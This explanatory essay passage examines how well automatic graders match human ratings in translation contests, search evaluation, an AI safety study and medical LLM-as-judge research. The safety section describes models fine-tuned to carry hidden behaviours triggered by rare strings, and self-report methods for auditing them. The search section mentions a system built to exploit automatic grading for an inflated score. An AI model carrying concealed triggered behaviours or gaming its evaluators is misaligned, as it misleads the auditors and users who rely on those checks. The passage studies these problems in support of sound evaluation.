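The correlation between raters was only 0.23 in English–Chinese, where 0.2 points separated the top two machines. In Serbian, some raters marked every word as an error if a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and gave such passages scores from 10 to 90. A translation researcher re-rated 40 documents in nine translations and concluded that raters might have scored two systems too low and two others too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better than the human translation.

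Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The organisers suggest this may reflect how hard translation is, or the raters' own preferences in style and wording.

The 2026 contest has also released its human ratings. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 rated items and 48 systems. These ratings should help with questions that machine grades left open, including one from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). FACET is a grader that ranked the translations before its developers had any human ratings. It put machine drafts corrected by a person at the top, with an average rank of 1.3, and translations written from scratch by a person in the middle, at 13.3. The corrected drafts may be better, but FACET might also favour machine-written text, which a corrected draft still partly is. Its developers say they can't distinguish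 between the explanations they considered without human judgements.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) compared its developers' grader with ten people on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The grader ranked fourth among the 11 raters. The developers also use it to score their own translation models, but the comparison did not test whether it treats those models and their rivals alike.

### Search engines

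Researchers tried to rank search engines without human ratings long before language models could grade. In 2001, Ian Soboroff, Charles Nicholas and Patrick Cahan used results from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by a US government institute. People had already judged which documents were relevant to each query. The three researchers drew documents at random from those the engines had returned and treated them as the relevant ones, in place of the human judgements. The new rankings correlated positively with the official ones but predicted the best engines poorly. A likely reason is that random draws favour documents that many engines return, so an engine gets no credit for finding good documents that the others miss.

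Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues, including Soboroff, compared a language model's relevance grades with human ones at TREC in 2024. The two sets of grades ranked the competing systems similarly, and the researchers concluded that the model's grades could replace human ones for ranking systems. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disagreed. They questioned whether the evidence would hold for later systems built to improve on today's best. They also described an entry that was designed to exploit automatic grading and got an artificially high score.

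Their first objection is stronger than it may seem, because a grader can achieve a high correlation over a long list and still get the order at the top wrong. Sixty systems form 1,770 pairs. If a grader reversed the order of the top five and got everything else right, only ten pairs would be wrong and Kendall's τ would still be 0.99. But a team that used this ranking to choose one system would pick the fifth best.

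### Hidden behaviours in language models

In one AI safety study, human ratings supported the main comparison but gave smaller numbers. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) can give a model a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, such as answering in French whenever a prompt contains a certain string. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a small add-on called SAR that makes such a model describe its own hidden behaviour, and compared it with an earlier method, Introspection Adapters (IA).

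Each method produced 500 self-reports from each of eight fine-tuned models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. GPT-5.4 mini graded whether each report named the right behaviour. If a report didn't, GPT-5.4 mini also judged whether it described a made-up behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński call this a hallucination, and it could send an auditor looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

The researchers then had four people (the first author and three unpaid volunteers) and two models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) check samples of the grader's final labels. The raters saw neither the grader's verdict nor which method had produced a report. The researchers oversampled rare cases and weighted the results to correct for this. They checked final labels because each one combined several of the grader's decisions, and a total can be misleading even when most of the decisions behind it are correct.

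| Who judged the reports | Hallucinations with IA | Hallucinations with SAR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, the original grader | 59% | 29% | 51% |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 41% |
| The two models | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| The three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 22% |

Every group of raters found fewer hallucinations with SAR, so the direction of the result held, but its size is less certain. The paper still says that SAR "roughly halves" the rate, although the ratings support a reduction of only 22% to 41%. The correction also covers only part of the grading. It rechecks whether a report that missed the target was a hallucination, but still relies on the grader to identify which reports missed.

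The volunteers are the most independent raters, and their ratings changed the estimate the most. Their figure is also the least precise, because they rated only some of the sampled reports. The two models' figures were closer to the original grader's. This is a reason to keep human and machine raters in separate rows, as Kutsyk and Zieliński did, because pooling all six raters gives a result that is partly another round of machine grading.

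The grader was less reliable at telling broad reports from narrow ones. Broad reports described a general tendency, such as telling lies, while narrow ones only repeated details from the training examples. For a model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the grader counted 420 broad reports out of 500 with SAR and none with IA. Raters accepted only about a third of the reports the grader had called broad, which would reduce the 420 to between 110 and 150. SAR still leads for this model, because IA started from zero and raters found hardly any broad reports among those the grader had called narrow.

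The human ratings reversed the result for another model, which had learned to bring up German nationalism. The grader had counted 37 broad reports for IA and 13 for SAR, but the corrected figures are about 4 and 11.

In six of the seven settings, the grader's figures and the corrected figures agreed on which method more often named the right behaviour at all. The exception was again the German model. According to the grader, 9% of IA's reports and 3% of SAR's were right, but the corrected figures are 15% and 40%. The grader had marked nearly all of these reports "no", so even a modest share of wrong "no" verdicts means that it missed many correct reports. But each correction rests on only about seven human-rated reports for each type of verdict, "yes" or "no". If the raters had judged just one of the rejected reports differently, SAR's figure would have moved by about 14 percentage points.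 There are too few ratings to trust either ordering.

On whether a report named the right behaviour, the first author and the two model raters agreed more with one another (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66) than with the grader (0.41 to 0.61). The grader tended to err towards "yes", giving about 25% more "yes" verdicts than the human majority. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore describe their published success rates as closer to an upper bound. The grader, GPT-5.4 mini, is a small model, and a stronger one might have needed less correction.

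### Medicine, where the second stage is often thin

Many medical projects provide little basis for comparing machine grades with human ratings. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models as graders.

| What the study did | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Involved no human evaluators | 13 |
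| Involved one to four | 21 |
| Involved five or more | 15 |
| Reported no test for bias in the grader | 36 |
| Tested whether the order of the answers mattered | 3 |
| Tested whether the grader favoured its own model's outputs | 2 |
| Tested whether the grader's scores stayed stable over time | 0 |

The median number of human evaluators was two across all the studies, and three among the 36 that used any. Two evaluators aren't necessarily too few, since two doctors could each rate 500 answers. But so small a group provides little evidence of how much doctors in general would disagree, and the raters' shared habits may be mistaken for the truth.

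Not all of the 36 studies with evaluators measured the grader's errors. In some, experts only looked over a sample of the grader's results, without comparing verdicts item by item. They could catch an absurd grade this way, but they couldn't calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and they may have seen the grades before forming their own view.

Most of the graders in the review were GPT models. They did the grading in 36 of the studies, and 27 used no other family of models. Li and colleagues warn that GPT graders may share the blind spots of the GPT models whose answers they grade.

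In the two largest comparisons, graders agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. In HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, agreement measured by macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. In MedHELM, which involved 49 clinicians, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at an intraclass correlation of 0.47, and clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43. These are good results if the model is meant to replace one doctor's opinion. They are much less reassuring for a release decision, because doctors who agree this weakly can't all be right about which answers are safe. The review's search ended in January 2026, so it doesn't cover today's strongest graders.

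### Comparisons that don't exist

The translation contest has published a comparison of machine grades with human ratings because its official results depend on human ratings. Kutsyk and Zieliński have one because they chose to check their labels and publish the results that went against them. If a team's machine scores look plausible and it never asks anyone to rate the outputs, there is no record of whether it was right. The dental-coaching project has no such record yet because its expert stage hasn't happened.

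Published comparisons therefore can't show how often machine grades mislead in ordinary use. Teams that collect human ratings may be more careful than most, and so may have better graders than average. But a contest with a public ranking gives developers a much stronger reason to optimise for the metrics than a company's internal test of two prompt drafts does. The quality of the graders in the 13 medical studies without human evaluators is unknown.
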